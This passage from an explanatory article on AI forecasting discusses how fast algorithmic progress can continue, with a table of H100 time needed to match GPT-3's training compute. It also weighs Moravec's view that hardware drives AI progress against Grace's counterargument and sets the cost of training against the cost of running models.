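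The higher rates can't last long on a fixed task. GPT-3's training took 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020. The table shows how long one H100, running at peak speed, would need to match it after five years at each rate.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Total gain in five years | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 240 | 15 days |
| 6-fold | 7,800 | 11 hours |
| 16-fold | 1 million | 5 minutes |
| 60-fold | 780 million | 0.4 seconds |

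The last two are clearly unrealistic, though they could be accurate for the first year or so after a new ability appears, when the easiest savings are available.

### Is hardware the main constraint?

Moravec believed that AI improves at the pace at which researchers get faster computers. Robot vision systems with 1 million instructions per second could follow a white line, and those with 100 million could follow a road. According to Epoch AI's summary of Cotra's report, many successful neural network designs had existed for decades and became competitive only when researchers had enough computing to train them. Improvement since 2020 "really has come from compute", according to the 2026 review. Even algorithmic progress depends partly on hardware, since researchers need chips to test their ideas.

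The opposing view is that hardware is necessary but does not determine when human-level AI arrives. Grace suggested that if the world passed the point of human-level hardware and nothing happened, hardware could not be all that mattered. By her figures, enough computing to match Moravec's estimate for the brain cost less than $100 an hour from about 2009 and $3 an hour in 2015, and no human-level AI appeared in either year. Unless the brain needs far more computing than Moravec thought, this rules out the strongest version of the hardware view, that a computer as powerful as a brain would soon lead to a machine as capable as one.

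The test is much less informative about training costs. Running a model at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s costs a few dollars an hour, but Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million. Hardware can therefore be cheap enough for running human-level AI while still being too expensive for training it.
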